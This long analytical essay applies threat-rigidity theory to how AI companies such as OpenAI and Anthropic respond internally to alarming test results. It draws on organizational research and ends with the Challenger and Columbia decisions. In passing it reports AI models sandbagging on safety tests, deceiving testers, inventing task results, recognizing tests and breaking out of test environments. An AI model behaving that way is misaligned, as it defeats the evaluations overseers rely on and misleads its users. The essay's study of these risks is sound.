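# How AI developers respond internally to evidence that their models may be unsafe

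## Alarming test results and the theory of threat rigidity

Companies that build large AI models test them for dangerous abilities and bad behavior, mostly before release but increasingly during training. Sometimes a result is alarming. Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks, and its testers report that the model, given ordinary hacking tools, broke into a well-defended practice network without human guidance. The sales staff have already promised the model to customers, and a rival will probably release something comparable within the month. Someone has to decide who hears about the result, who makes the final decision on the release date, and what, if anything, the company will do differently.

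OpenAI has faced a situation close to this. It announced in *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, that Astra, a model it had not yet released, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. That ability put Astra at the highest danger level in OpenAI's own rules.

Large AI developers have written rules for responding to alarming test results. But according to a theory that organizational researchers call threat rigidity, threatened people, groups and organizations tend to restrict information, concentrate control and rely on well-learned responses, whether or not they have rules. If the theory holds for AI companies, the rules may fail just when a company needs them. To judge a particular case, an observer can ask whether control moved to fewer people, whether information narrowed, whether money and staff shifted,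 and whether the way of working changed. Answering these questions requires comparing what happened with how the decision should be made on paper.

### Abilities, tendencies and thresholds

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two kinds. Scalable evaluations run automatically on every model the framework covers, and each has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI set beforehand as a sign that the model may have become dangerous. Deep dives are slower and more expensive: experts attack the model by hand, outside evaluators examine it, or biologists run laboratory studies. To find out how much an attacker could get from the model, testers use a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request and connect it to the best software tools available. They treat its results as a lower bound because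 someone may later find a way to get more out of it.

The consequences of a score depend on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards. A published set of rules linking evaluation results to safeguards is called a safety framework. OpenAI's framework covers three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches the High threshold if it would significantly increase an existing danger, and OpenAI may then release it only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. It reaches the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to sell the model, and its guideline is to halt further development until it has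 specified what safeguards would be adequate.

For hacking, a model counts as High if it removes the bottlenecks that hold attackers back, for instance by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It counts as Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. The model in the example would probably be at High, and people inside the company would be arguing about whether it was Critical. The harm OpenAI has in mind is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

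All of this concerns ability, meaning what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted badly on its own. Tests can also reveal bad tendencies, such as lying to users or trying to get out of the closed environment in which engineers run the model, when nobody asked it to. Testers measure an ability by pushing the model as hard as they can, but to find a tendency they have to watch what it does in situations that look ordinary. A company can contain a dangerous ability with filters, monitoring and restricted access, without changing the model. A bad tendency casts doubt on the training that produced it, and sometimes on the tests, because a model that deceives its users may also deceive its testers. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for a model performing differently in a safety test than it would in real use. It plans to respond by finding a testing method that overcomes the problem,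 or else by assuming a cautiously high estimate of what the model can do.

OpenAI defines all its thresholds by what a model is able to do. Evidence that a model tends to behave badly matters mainly once the model has reached High, when the company has to show that its safeguards would hold even if the model worked to undermine them. Below High, the framework doesn't require any safeguard in response to a finding that a model deceives people, though OpenAI has other safety measures that may apply. A tester who finds deception may therefore have to persuade colleagues that it matters, while one who finds a dangerous ability can point to a threshold the company set in advance.

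### The path of a result at OpenAI

The public version of the Preparedness Framework is version 2, dated 15 April 2025, and it appears to have stayed in force into November 2026. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was replacing it. The rewrite followed the first warnings about Astra and an incident in which another unreleased model, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify its newer training practices. Its *Safety* news page listed no new Preparedness Framework among its posts from 7 October to 9 November. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the rules before any of its models reached Critical, but Astra seems to have reached that level before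 the update.

Under version 2, staff run the automated evaluations and write up the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that affects how to read them. Who does this work came into dispute in July 2026, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI says the team remains.

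The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. Test scores alone don't settle the finding, because the group also weighs the quality of the tests and any other evidence. This discretion can lead to more caution. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which sets out how the company meets Californian and European law, OpenAI says it has treated models as over a threshold merely because it could not rule this out. But the same discretion would also allow a committee under pressure to explain away an inconvenient score.

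If the model crosses the threshold, staff write a second document, the Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the remaining risk. The group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards too weak and proposes better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

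OpenAI's advisory group can only make recommendations. The final decision belongs to what OpenAI calls Leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership can reject the group's advice, accept whatever risk remains, or decide without the group's participation. OpenAI states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decision within the group. An adviser who often recommends delaying Leadership's plans therefore depends on Leadership for reappointment.

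The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. It can examine the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But a release does not have to wait for the committee, so a reversal depends on directors learning of the matter in time and choosing to step in.

The rules also let the group fast-track a report when a severe risk develops quickly, while its chair coordinates an immediate response with Leadership. In practice, this could leave the matter to two people. OpenAI may also relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasons, and employees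 may request a summary of the test results, with limits for highly sensitive information.

### The path at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, the fifth version since February. Under the policy, the decision depends on a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all of the company's released models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic can deploy a new model before the next report, but if the model is significantly more capable than those whose risks the company has already analyzed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis.

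Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The draft and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it affects release and further development. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between them. After approving the report, they share it, their decision and the internal criticism with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees with a say in choosing the board.

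Directors and trustees thus normally learn of a decision after it is made. However, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. This check is stricter than OpenAI's, which on paper leaves the decision to the chief executive and relies on a public announcement.

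In another respect, the policy now commits Anthropic to less. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Since February 2026, the policy has listed for each threshold Anthropic's own plans and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow on its own.

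Two of Anthropic's four current thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could carry out sabotage, and one covers the automation of research. None covers hacking as such, so the model in the example would not cross a threshold just by breaking into a network, though its hacking could well appear in a Risk Report. The sabotage threshold gives a model's tendencies a more definite role than they have at OpenAI, because Anthropic commits to reporting what its systems are inclined to do as well as what they can do.

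Under the written policy, the findings also reach more people. At least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with few redactions. Employees who suspect a breach of the policy can choose who receives their complaint, and the options must include a board member if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. According to the change log in Anthropic (2026), the Trust gained the power in April to request an outside review.

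Safety decisions at both companies therefore normally go to the chief executive, who at Anthropic makes them with one colleague. A chief executive deciding a safety question is thus not evidence of threat rigidity, but a departure from the usual process would be, such as a decision that bypasses the advisory group or a report that unusually few people may read. Both documents were also written by the companies themselves and describe what each intends to do. Only the record of actual cases can show whether they do it.

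### What a threat does to an organization

Organizational researchers Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton proposed the theory of threat rigidity in 1981. They based it on existing studies and gathered no new data. Psych Safety's *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, a summary for practitioners with the same title as the paper, sets out the steps of their argument.

The sequence begins with a threat to the vital interests of a person, group or organization. People then attend to less information and use fewer channels to find things out. Control also shifts to fewer people, higher in the hierarchy, which the 1981 paper calls "constriction of control." Both changes push toward the dominant response, which is whatever the person or organization has learned best. People who take in less information will notice less of what is unusual about the present case, and a few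 hurried executives will tend to choose from what they already know how to do.

At the company with the hacking model, narrowing might mean holding a meeting about the one disputed score without inviting the tester who thinks the test was too easy. Control would centralize if the chief executive took the question away from the advisory committee. For a company that has released a dozen models, the well-learned response is to add a filter and release the next model.

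Staw and colleagues argued that the same sequence occurs in individuals, groups and organizations. For individuals they drew on laboratory experiments on stress, largely from the 1940s and 1950s. For groups they used research on cohesion and conformity, and for organizations, studies of crisis and retrenchment. The sequence can occur at one level without occurring at another. An engineer may stay calm and curious in a company whose managers have stopped reading her memos, so researchers can infer little about the company from her state of mind, or about her state of mind from the company.

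### Threats that unite and threats that divide

Later writers mostly cite the theory for its prediction that a threatened group will draw together. Staw, Sandelands and Dutton predicted this only if the group blames the threat on something outside itself and believes it can win. Members then support their existing leaders and press one another to agree. They ignore solutions that differ from the favored one and play down dissenting views. As Psych Safety points out, people inside the group may experience this as loyalty and resolve, which makes it hard to recognize as a problem.

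If members blame the threat on the group's own failings, or do not expect to overcome it, the theory instead predicts that cohesion will fall, the leaders' position will weaken, members will dissent more openly and control will loosen.

The psychologist Irving Janis had earlier attributed a series of policy disasters to groupthink, the tendency of close-knit groups to agree too easily. Staw and colleagues observed that every one of Janis's cases involved an external threat. They also cited an experiment in which making a group more cohesive did not worsen its decisions, contrary to Janis's prediction. The threat may therefore come first and cause the bad decisions that Janis blamed on cohesion. If so, making a team less close-knit would do little to prevent them.

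An alarming test result can involve both internal and external threats. The company's own training produced the model, but a rival may also be about to release a competing product, and a regulator or newspaper may be asking questions. The theory predicts that staff who see the rival as the threat, and think they can beat it, will unite behind the release date, while staff who see the threat in the model, or in how the company built it, will start to argue. A company may have both groups, and how executives describe the problem in the first few days could affect which one grows.

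The condition also makes the theory harder to test. If observers can decide afterwards whom the members blamed and whether they expected to win, they can make the theory fit either unity or open conflict. A fair test has to establish those beliefs independently of the outcome.

### When rigidity helps

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton called threat rigidity two-edged because it can raise an organization's chances of survival and also its chances of extinction. In their 1981 model, the result depends on how much the surroundings have changed. Under gradual change, the present problem resembles earlier ones, so a well-learned response that worked before probably still fits. A group that carries it out quickly and in unison does better than one that stops to reconsider everything. Under radical change, the group learned its response in conditions that no longer exist. Rigidity then makes the threat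 worse, and the narrowing of information adds to the harm by hiding signs that the old response is failing. Sutcliffe and Vogus (2003), two scholars of organizational resilience, remarked that the term "rigidity" had acquired a negative connotation its inventors never intended. *Mitigating maladaptive threat rigidity responses to crisis*, a later review for emergency managers, similarly concludes that habitual responses sometimes work but are often harmful against a large and unforeseen threat.

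The hard part for an AI company is telling the two situations apart, because they can look alike on the day the result arrives. If a new model scores slightly higher than the last one on a familiar test, the standard procedure of retesting, adjusting the filters and releasing the model may be right, and treating every such score as a crisis would waste the safety staff's time. But if the model can do something that no earlier model could, the same procedure may miss the danger altogether.

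The theory draws on studies that used overlapping rather than identical ideas of threat and control, and its authors acknowledged that this made their conclusions more speculative than they would have liked. Psych Safety adds that the parallel between the three levels is better treated as a well-argued proposition than as an established fact. More than forty years after the theory appeared, DeBode and colleagues (2025) reviewed later research in *Old Habits Die Hard* and still asked scholars to clarify which threats produce rigid responses.

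## How the theory has fared in tests, and what it predicts for an AI company

Threat rigidity combines several claims, which researchers have mostly tested one at a time, with uneven results. Studies of small groups support the prediction about information somewhat more than the prediction about control. In whole companies, researchers have found routines that were hard to change, but also large new investments and bursts of invention.

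### Who listens and who speaks up

In 1985 Deborah Gladstein and Nora Reilly published an experiment in which 24 groups ran companies in a business simulation called Tycoon. Groups under threat used less information to make decisions, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that influence will shift to fewer members. The experiment found no such shift, though with only 24 groups a modest one could have gone undetected. The 1981 paper described the two changes as parts of one response, but here only the first was observed. Even if executives at a company under threat leave a decision with the usual committee, they may therefore give that committee less information.

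In *Group Decision Making Under Stress*, Driskell and Salas (1991) tested the prediction about control on 78 male students at a US Navy technical school. Each student worked with a partner he saw only on a screen, who was in fact a recording. Some students met him as Lieutenant Webster, who outranked them, and others as Seaman Webster, whom they outranked. To create stress, the researchers told some students that a little tear gas would enter the room during the task, though none did, and that only their own final score would count for the team.

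The students looked at 25 slides, each showing two checkerboard patterns, and chose the one they thought had more white. After seeing their partner's choice, they could change their own. The slides gave no real basis for an answer and the partner usually disagreed, so the experiment measured how often students stuck to their first choice. Without stress, students who outranked their partner stuck to it in 73 percent of disagreements, and with stress in about 60 percent. Among lower-ranking students, the figure fell from 57 to 41 percent. Both groups therefore gave way more often under stress, by about the same amount. If stress centralized control, the higher-ranking students should have given way less often.

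Earlier experiments had produced mixed results. Driskell and Salas cite a 1958 study in which groups under stress were more willing to accept their leader's suggestions, and a 1955 study in which four-person groups under stress asked for more opinions and discussed more. In research on military teams, members deferred more to leaders, but leaders also asked members for more input.

In the Navy experiment, every student saw his partner's opinion on every slide, so nobody had to decide whether to speak, a step that matters in real organizations. Driskell and Salas also describe research on airline crews, in which junior members sometimes kept valuable information from the captain under stress. In one simulator study, captains pretended to be partly incapacitated during the final approach, and a quarter of the flights "crashed" because the first officer did not take over. Under stress, a leader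 may therefore become more willing to listen while subordinates become less willing to talk. An AI executive could honestly report having welcomed objections to a release without having heard any that staff held.

Outside the laboratory, threat usually comes with uncertainty, and the two may affect a group differently. Threat may make a group want someone to take charge, while uncertainty gives it a reason to consult anyone who might understand the problem. Linda Argote, Marlene Turner and Mark Fichman therefore treated threat and uncertainty as separate influences in their 1989 experiment on group structure, *To Centralize or Not to Centralize*. An alarming test result tends to bring both, so if a company's leaders consult widely after seeing one, an observer can't easily tell whether the threat had no effect or the uncertainty outweighed it.

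### Spending more while working the same way

Clark Gilbert's *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia* (2005) gave researchers a more precise way to study whole companies. Drawing on 62 interviews, Gilbert studied how eight newspapers responded to the rise of digital media and found two kinds of failure to change. Resource rigidity is a failure to change where money, staff and attention go, while routine rigidity is a failure to change how people do the work, even when more money and staff go into it.

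At the newspapers, a strong sense of threat had opposite effects on resources and routines. Managers who saw the internet as a danger to their business found money for it, but the same alarm made their routines more rigid. Authority moved upward, staff experimented less, and the new websites looked much like the printed paper. According to *Overcoming organizational inertia when a paradigm change is necessary*, a digest of this research from the business school ESCP, Gilbert considered a perception of threat both necessary and sufficient for overcoming resource rigidity. To address the rigid routines, he proposed a separate unit whose managers could treat the new technology as an opportunity while the parent company's alarm kept the unit funded.

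This finding implies that changes in an AI company's resources and changes in its routines should be assessed separately. Suppose a lab doubles its safety staff after a bad result, and the new employees run the same tests on the same schedule and report to the same managers. The lab has shifted resources and can truthfully announce a large investment in safety, but its routines have not changed. An observer who asked only whether the company had responded would miss this.

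Gilbert's account has held up only in part. In *Opportunity/Threat Perception and Inertia in Response to Discontinuous Change*, König, Graf-Vlachy and Schöberl (2021) tried to replicate it with long-run data on book retailing and telecommunications, and found cases that did not fit. They concluded that "threat" combines two judgments: whether managers expect a loss or a gain, and how much control they believe they have. An imminent loss led managers to free up resources only when they felt moderately in control, perhaps because spending seems pointless to managers who feel helpless and unnecessary to those who feel fully in control. The prospect of a gain could also lead them to free up resources, if they considered the change important and felt strongly in control of it. When managers expected a loss and felt little control, they could fail to shift money, which could make routines even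 more rigid. FORRT's catalog of replications lists the outcome as "mixed" under the title of Gilbert's paper, *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*.

Both teams developed their explanations from the cases they studied, so the rule about moderate control still needs to be tested on new cases. The industries also had years to adapt, while an AI company with a release date may have weeks. Nobody has shown that the same pattern appears over such a short period.

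Not all research on companies finds that threatened firms become rigid. Furr and Snow, in *Threat Rigidity or Threat Action?*, followed the whole carburetor industry over twenty years as a new technology threatened to displace its product. The firms reallocated effort, recombined what they knew and produced an unexpected burst of innovative performance, which Furr and Snow call a "last gasp." They take this as evidence that threatened firms are active and inventive. Gilbert's distinction suggests another reading, since a firm that responds to a new technology by building a better carburetor is inventing within the work it already knows. Furr and Snow also warn that the burst can give established firms false hope. An AI company's equivalent of the better carburetor might be a much better filter on the outputs of a model whose training has gone wrong.

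Asija and Ringov provide more direct support for the theory in *How the Threat of Knowledge Loss Drives Firms' R&D Dynamism*. They used a quasi-natural experiment, in which outside events expose firms to a threat in a way that allows a nearly experimental comparison. The threat of losing knowledge made firms' research and development less dynamic, though some firms remained adaptive. This design addresses a problem with case studies, where a firm's rigidity may have come before the threat and caused it.

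### Rival predictions about bad results

Two older theories predict that bad news will make organizations more willing to change. In the behavioral theory of the firm, which Richard Cyert and James March set out in 1963, managers compare results with an aspiration level, the performance they consider acceptable. When results fall below it, they search for solutions until performance recovers or they lower the aspiration level. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and they take more risk to avoid a loss than to secure a gain. Given a choice between a certain loss of $500 and a coin toss between losing $1,000 and losing nothing, most people choose the coin toss.

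After a bad result, threat rigidity predicts that a firm will fall back on familiar responses, the behavioral theory predicts that it will search for solutions, and prospect theory predicts that it will gamble. *Less Likely to Fail* (Audia and Greve, 2006) found only six earlier studies that showed how firms' willingness to take risks changed when performance was below the aspiration level. Four suggested that firms took more risk, and two suggested that they took less.

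Audia and Greve thought the answer might depend on how close a firm was to failing. They built on March and Zur Shapira's observation that managers shift their attention between the aspiration level and the survival point, where performance is so low that the firm fails. Managers who focus on the aspiration level take risks to reach it, while those who focus on the survival point avoid risk because they see each further loss as bringing the firm closer to failure. Since large firms can survive more bad years, their managers should usually focus on the aspiration level.

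They tested this on 11 Japanese shipbuilders with between 538 and 78,104 employees, using data from 1974 to 1995. They treated expanding a factory as the risky decision, because specialized shipyard equipment is hard to sell if demand collapses. When returns fell below what the firm was used to, small firms invested less, while large firms either did not react or invested more, depending on the measure. The researchers' estimates for return on equity imply that a further drop of ten percentage points left the smallest firm with machinery worth about 7 percent less than it would otherwise have had, and the largest with about 30 percent more. The difference remained after they accounted for cash flow, so a lack of money at small firms does not fully explain it. Falling behind other shipbuilders had no clear effect, so managers seem to have judged their firms against their own past performance.

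The pattern comes from 11 firms in one industry, and it covers investment but not who attended meetings or what they heard. Still, it gives a reason to expect AI companies to respond differently to the same test score. A lab inside a rich and profitable corporation resembles the large shipbuilder, while a lab that depends on its next round of funding, and whose investors expect a new model this quarter, may be much closer to its survival point, whatever its size.

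The comparison fails because avoiding risk has a less clear meaning for an AI lab than for a shipbuilder. For a shipbuilder, the cautious choice was plainly not to build. A lab with an unsafe model endangers its funding if it delays release and its users if it doesn't, so a prediction that managers will "avoid risk" doesn't settle which they will choose. A rigid response isn't necessarily a cautious one, since a lab's familiar response may be to release the model on schedule.

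In 2007, Katsuhiko Shimizu proposed that the behavioral theory applies to small losses and threat rigidity to large ones, and he found preliminary support in a study of American companies selling off businesses. De Schryver, in *The Problem of Unobservables in Organizational Learning Theories*, objects that this avoids the dispute. The 1981 paper covered anything that feels threatening, and people at a company can feel threatened even when it is in no danger of closing. Shimizu's distinction therefore hardly exempts an AI company with plenty of money from threat rigidity if its executives are frightened of what the model might do.

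### Loss of resources and loss of control

Another way to reconcile the theories is to distinguish threats by what managers think they are about to lose. Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001), in *Organizational actions in response to threats and opportunities*, separated the kind of threat covered by threat rigidity from the kind covered by prospect theory. In their data, threats, but not opportunities, had the effects that earlier research predicted, and those effects depended partly on the characteristics of the organization.

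*Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change* (George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2006) explains the distinction. Prospect theory grew out of choices about losing definite amounts of something, such as money or lives. Threat rigidity grew out of crises in which people did not know what their actions would lead to and felt controlled by events. George and colleagues therefore expect managers who fear losing resources to try something new and risky, and managers who fear losing control to do what others in their field already accept. When Wisconsin cut funding for its state university system, for example, the university departed from its usual budgeting practices to win the money back. When pharmacists faced a challenge to their professional autonomy, they fell back on behavior their profession approved of.

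George and colleagues illustrate the argument with published cases like these but do not test it. They report that when managers rate an event on both dimensions, the ratings correlate only moderately, at about 0.50 to 0.56. This suggests that managers can feel one kind of threat without much of the other. When managers can't tell which kind they face, George and colleagues expect them to take two actions, one substantive and one symbolic, to fit the two readings. A lab might publish a safety commitment in the form its competitors use while its engineers try an unfamiliar change to training. It might also announce an overhaul and carry on as before. An observer can't tell from the announcement alone whether the lab has changed its practices.

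### A failed honesty test a month before release

A hypothetical lab plans to release a model in a month. Its testers give the model long assignments without telling it that one of its tools is broken, then check whether it admits that it could not finish. The lab's standard allows a model to invent results in at most 2 percent of these assignments, but the new model does so in 9 percent. When earlier models scored poorly, the lab trained them further on examples of honest reports and ran the test again.

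That procedure might work, but if the model has learned to recognize the test, the extra training could raise its score without changing its behavior elsewhere. Finding out would take different work, such as tracing which part of the training rewarded invented results, writing tests that don't resemble the old one, or checking whether models already on sale do the same thing.

The table gives three accounts of what the lab would do. "Problem-driven search" is what the behavioral theory predicts. "Commercial incentive" describes a lab that does whatever earns it the most money, unaffected by stress.

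| Question | Threat rigidity | Problem-driven search | Commercial incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does control centralize? | Yes. A few executives take the decision away from the people who normally make it. | No. The decision stays where it was, or draws in people who understand the fault. | Only if the sum at stake justifies senior attention. |
| Does information narrow? | Yes. Fewer people hear of the result, and doubts about the test drop out. | No. The lab runs more tests and asks more people. | Outside the company, yes. Inside, executives still want the facts. |
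| Do resources shift? | Little in the 1981 theory. On Gilbert's account they may grow, but they go to familiar work. | Yes, toward the fault, until the score is acceptable. | Toward whatever protects sales, which may or may not be the fault. |
| Do routines change? | No. The lab trains on more examples and repeats the test. | Yes, if the usual fix fails. | Only if changing costs less than the expected damage. |

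Several of these predictions overlap, so a lab's decision to release a model can't by itself show which theory explains its behavior. A lab that adds training examples, repeats the test and releases the model on time has done what threat rigidity predicts. But a profit-seeking company would do the same if it expected few customers to notice, and the behavioral theory predicts the same response if the usual fix worked.

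Threat rigidity predicts that people under pressure will pass up useful information even when it is easy to get. Suppose an extra test of whether a model deceives customers would take an afternoon and stay confidential. Executives who decline the test, or don't think of it, are better evidence for the theory than executives who release the model. A company that cares only about money should usually run the test, because it would want to estimate the cost of complaints, lawsuits and a recall. However, lawyers may advise a company not to create a record of a danger, so an observer would have to rule out legal advice as the reason.

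Managers may also disagree about whether there is a threat at all. De Schryver shows that this can happen even when they have the same information and fear failure equally, if they differ in what they consider acceptable. One executive in the example might regard 9 percent as a clear failure, while another might have been content with 10. In many businesses they could wait for the next results to resolve the disagreement, but here they have a month. According to De Schryver, the behavioral theory implies that they will work out a course both can accept, while threat rigidity implies that one will dominate and tell the other what to do. Meeting minutes and internal messages could show which happened.

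### Which threat the managers see

The failed test could threaten the lab in at least four ways, and managers who notice different ones should behave differently.

Some staff may think mainly of harm to the world, such as a model misleading doctors or engineers who rely on it. They don't fully understand the fault and can't be sure of correcting it, so by George and colleagues' reasoning they would fear losing control and turn to accepted procedures. But because the fault came from the lab's own training, the 1981 theory also predicts open dissent. Both could happen at once, with staff objecting loudly in internal discussions while the testing procedure stays the same.

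Managers who think mainly about a product delay face a loss they can estimate in dollars. Prospect theory suggests they will gamble on a quick fix to keep the release date, while the behavioral theory suggests they will look for a better fix. Threat rigidity is least likely to apply in this case, although outsiders may find it hard to tell an untried quick fix from a routine one.

Managers who think mainly about a rival they expect to beat will probably unite, as the 1981 theory predicts. If a tester then says that the repeated test proves nothing, colleagues may treat the objection as help for the rival.

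A regulator threatens the lab's freedom to make its own decisions. George and colleagues would expect managers to respond by copying what respected companies do. They mention Nike, which responded to criticism of employment practices in Asia by pointing to a code of conduct that an independent body would audit. The lab's equivalent might be a report in the usual format or a review by a well-known outside evaluator. Such a step can improve safety, but managers who choose it because others accept it may not ask whether it addresses the invented results.

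Any of these threats can become a matter of survival at a weak company. They also occur together, and the head of sales and the head of safety may each be worried about a different one. An observer therefore needs to know what worried the decision-makers, and cannot learn this from a description of the test result.

### What would count against the theory

DeBode, Mazzei and their co-authors found that researchers have often used threat rigidity without keeping to its assumptions and core arguments, and that when it applies remains largely unexplored. They asked for studies that follow its effects over time and across individuals, groups and organizations. Loose use makes the theory hard to refute, because if any failure to change after bad news counts as threat rigidity, almost every organization will seem to confirm it. But a company may keep its procedures because they work, or because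 it is big and slow. Audia and Greve found that large shipbuilders generally expanded their factories less, apart from any effect of performance.

De Schryver thinks the dispute with the behavioral theory will never have "a simple litmus test," because nobody can directly observe a restriction in how people process information. Observers can instead record what people do and say. In the honesty case, an observer could count how many people received the test report and compare that with the number for the previous release. The observer could also record the options managers considered, any requests for further tests, and which regular attendees missed the release meeting.

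A lab would count against the theory if its managers felt seriously threatened and nevertheless became more open and flexible, without a rule or outside body forcing them to. After the failed honesty test, they would send the report to more people than usual, leave the decision with the normal committee or give it to people closer to the work, and use a new method instead of the standard fix. One such case would prove little, because the theory describes a tendency. But the theory would be wrong about this industry if companies usually responded this way, especially if they opened up more after frightening results than after mildly disappointing ones.

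Labs that treated frightening and ordinary results the same way would also be evidence against the theory, even if they were secretive and centralized in both cases. Extra spending on safety would not be evidence against it, given what Gilbert found at the newspapers.

Messages and meeting notes from the first few days are the best evidence of what managers feared. Interviews given months later are much weaker evidence, because by then the managers know how the release went, and that may change what they remember fearing.

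## NASA before the loss of Challenger and Columbia

NASA lost the space shuttles Challenger in January 1986 and Columbia in February 2003, each with seven astronauts aboard. Both times, engineers had worried beforehand about the part that failed, and managers went ahead anyway. The evidence about what those managers knew and feared is better than for most accidents. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which reported in 1986, began questioning the people involved within weeks. The Columbia investigators also had emails, console logs and meeting transcripts made during the flight, before anyone knew how it would end.

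### The night before the Challenger launch

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was made in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings at each joint kept hot gas from escaping. Morton Thiokol built the boosters under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Two officials ranked above Marshall in the launch decision: Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle program, and Jesse Moore, who ran space flight for the whole agency.

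On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol engineers in Utah learned that the temperature in Florida might be about 26°F at launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight, in January 1985, had been at 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the boosters from that flight, had found coal-black grease between the rings, a sign that gas had blown past the first one. He blamed the cold, which hardens rubber, and compared pressing a cold ring into a gap to shoving in a brick instead of a sponge. The first ring had about 0.17 seconds after ignition to seal reliably. If it took longer, the second ring might not seal either.

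Gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F, which weakened the argument. Boisjoly replied that the traces from the colder flight were much worse, but he couldn't quantify the danger when asked. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get data on how well the rubber sprang back.

Thirty-four people joined a teleconference that began at 8:45 that evening. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed the reasoning. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by it but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy later acknowledged that he may have complained about waiting until April to launch, but he doubted that anyone in Utah heard him.

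Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes to talk privately and took thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept objecting until they felt nobody was listening. According to Boisjoly, the senior manager present, Jerald Mason, told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Four managers, including Lund, made the decision. They reasoned that O-rings with cuts much deeper than any erosion seen in flight had still sealed in tests, and that the second ring would be in position to seal if the first failed. Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

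Reinartz had decided earlier in the evening not to tell Aldrich about the dispute, although his deputy had urged him to. Near midnight, he and Mulloy phoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters and did not mention the O-rings. At about 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. Aldrich and Moore told the Presidential Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections, as did the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center. NASA launched Challenger at 11:38 a.m., and it broke apart 73 seconds later.

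Control clearly centralized at Thiokol, where about ten engineers attended the private discussion and four managers made the decision. At NASA, fewer people than usual handled the problem, but they were no more senior. Threat-rigidity theory predicts that decisions will move up the hierarchy, whereas Reinartz kept this one at his own level, and the commission criticized Marshall's general tendency to contain serious problems internally. The flow of information narrowed late in the process. The engineers had presented their charts to everyone on the call for around two hours, but the people above Marshall never learned of the disagreement.

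Engineers from Thiokol and Marshall had tested the seals during 1985, and Marshall had started buying new casings to test other joint designs, but the launch routine stayed the same. After a 1985 flight revealed serious seal erosion, NASA had imposed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy had waived it six times in a row.

The burden of proof shifted during the teleconference, to the engineers' disadvantage. Lund testified that Thiokol had always had to prove to Marshall that it was ready to fly, but that evening it had to try to prove that the motor would fail, which it couldn't do. Something similar happened the next morning over ice on the launch pad. The president of the shuttle division at Rockwell, which built the orbiter, told his staff in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought a launch was unsafe. The staff told NASA that they could not assure it was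 safe, and NASA's managers did not take this as a "no."

### Sixteen days with a damaged wing

The shuttle's fuel tank was coated in insulating foam. Its design requirements prohibited it from shedding debris, but it did so on most flights. Shuttles returned with an average of 143 dents in their heat-resistant tiles, and managers gradually came to see foam loss as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece of foam from the tank's bipod ramp damaged a booster. Managers had classified every previous loss of bipod ramp foam they knew of as an "In-Flight Anomaly," which had to be resolved or shown to be harmless before the next launch. This time they ordered a study instead, and let its deadline slip until after the next two flights.

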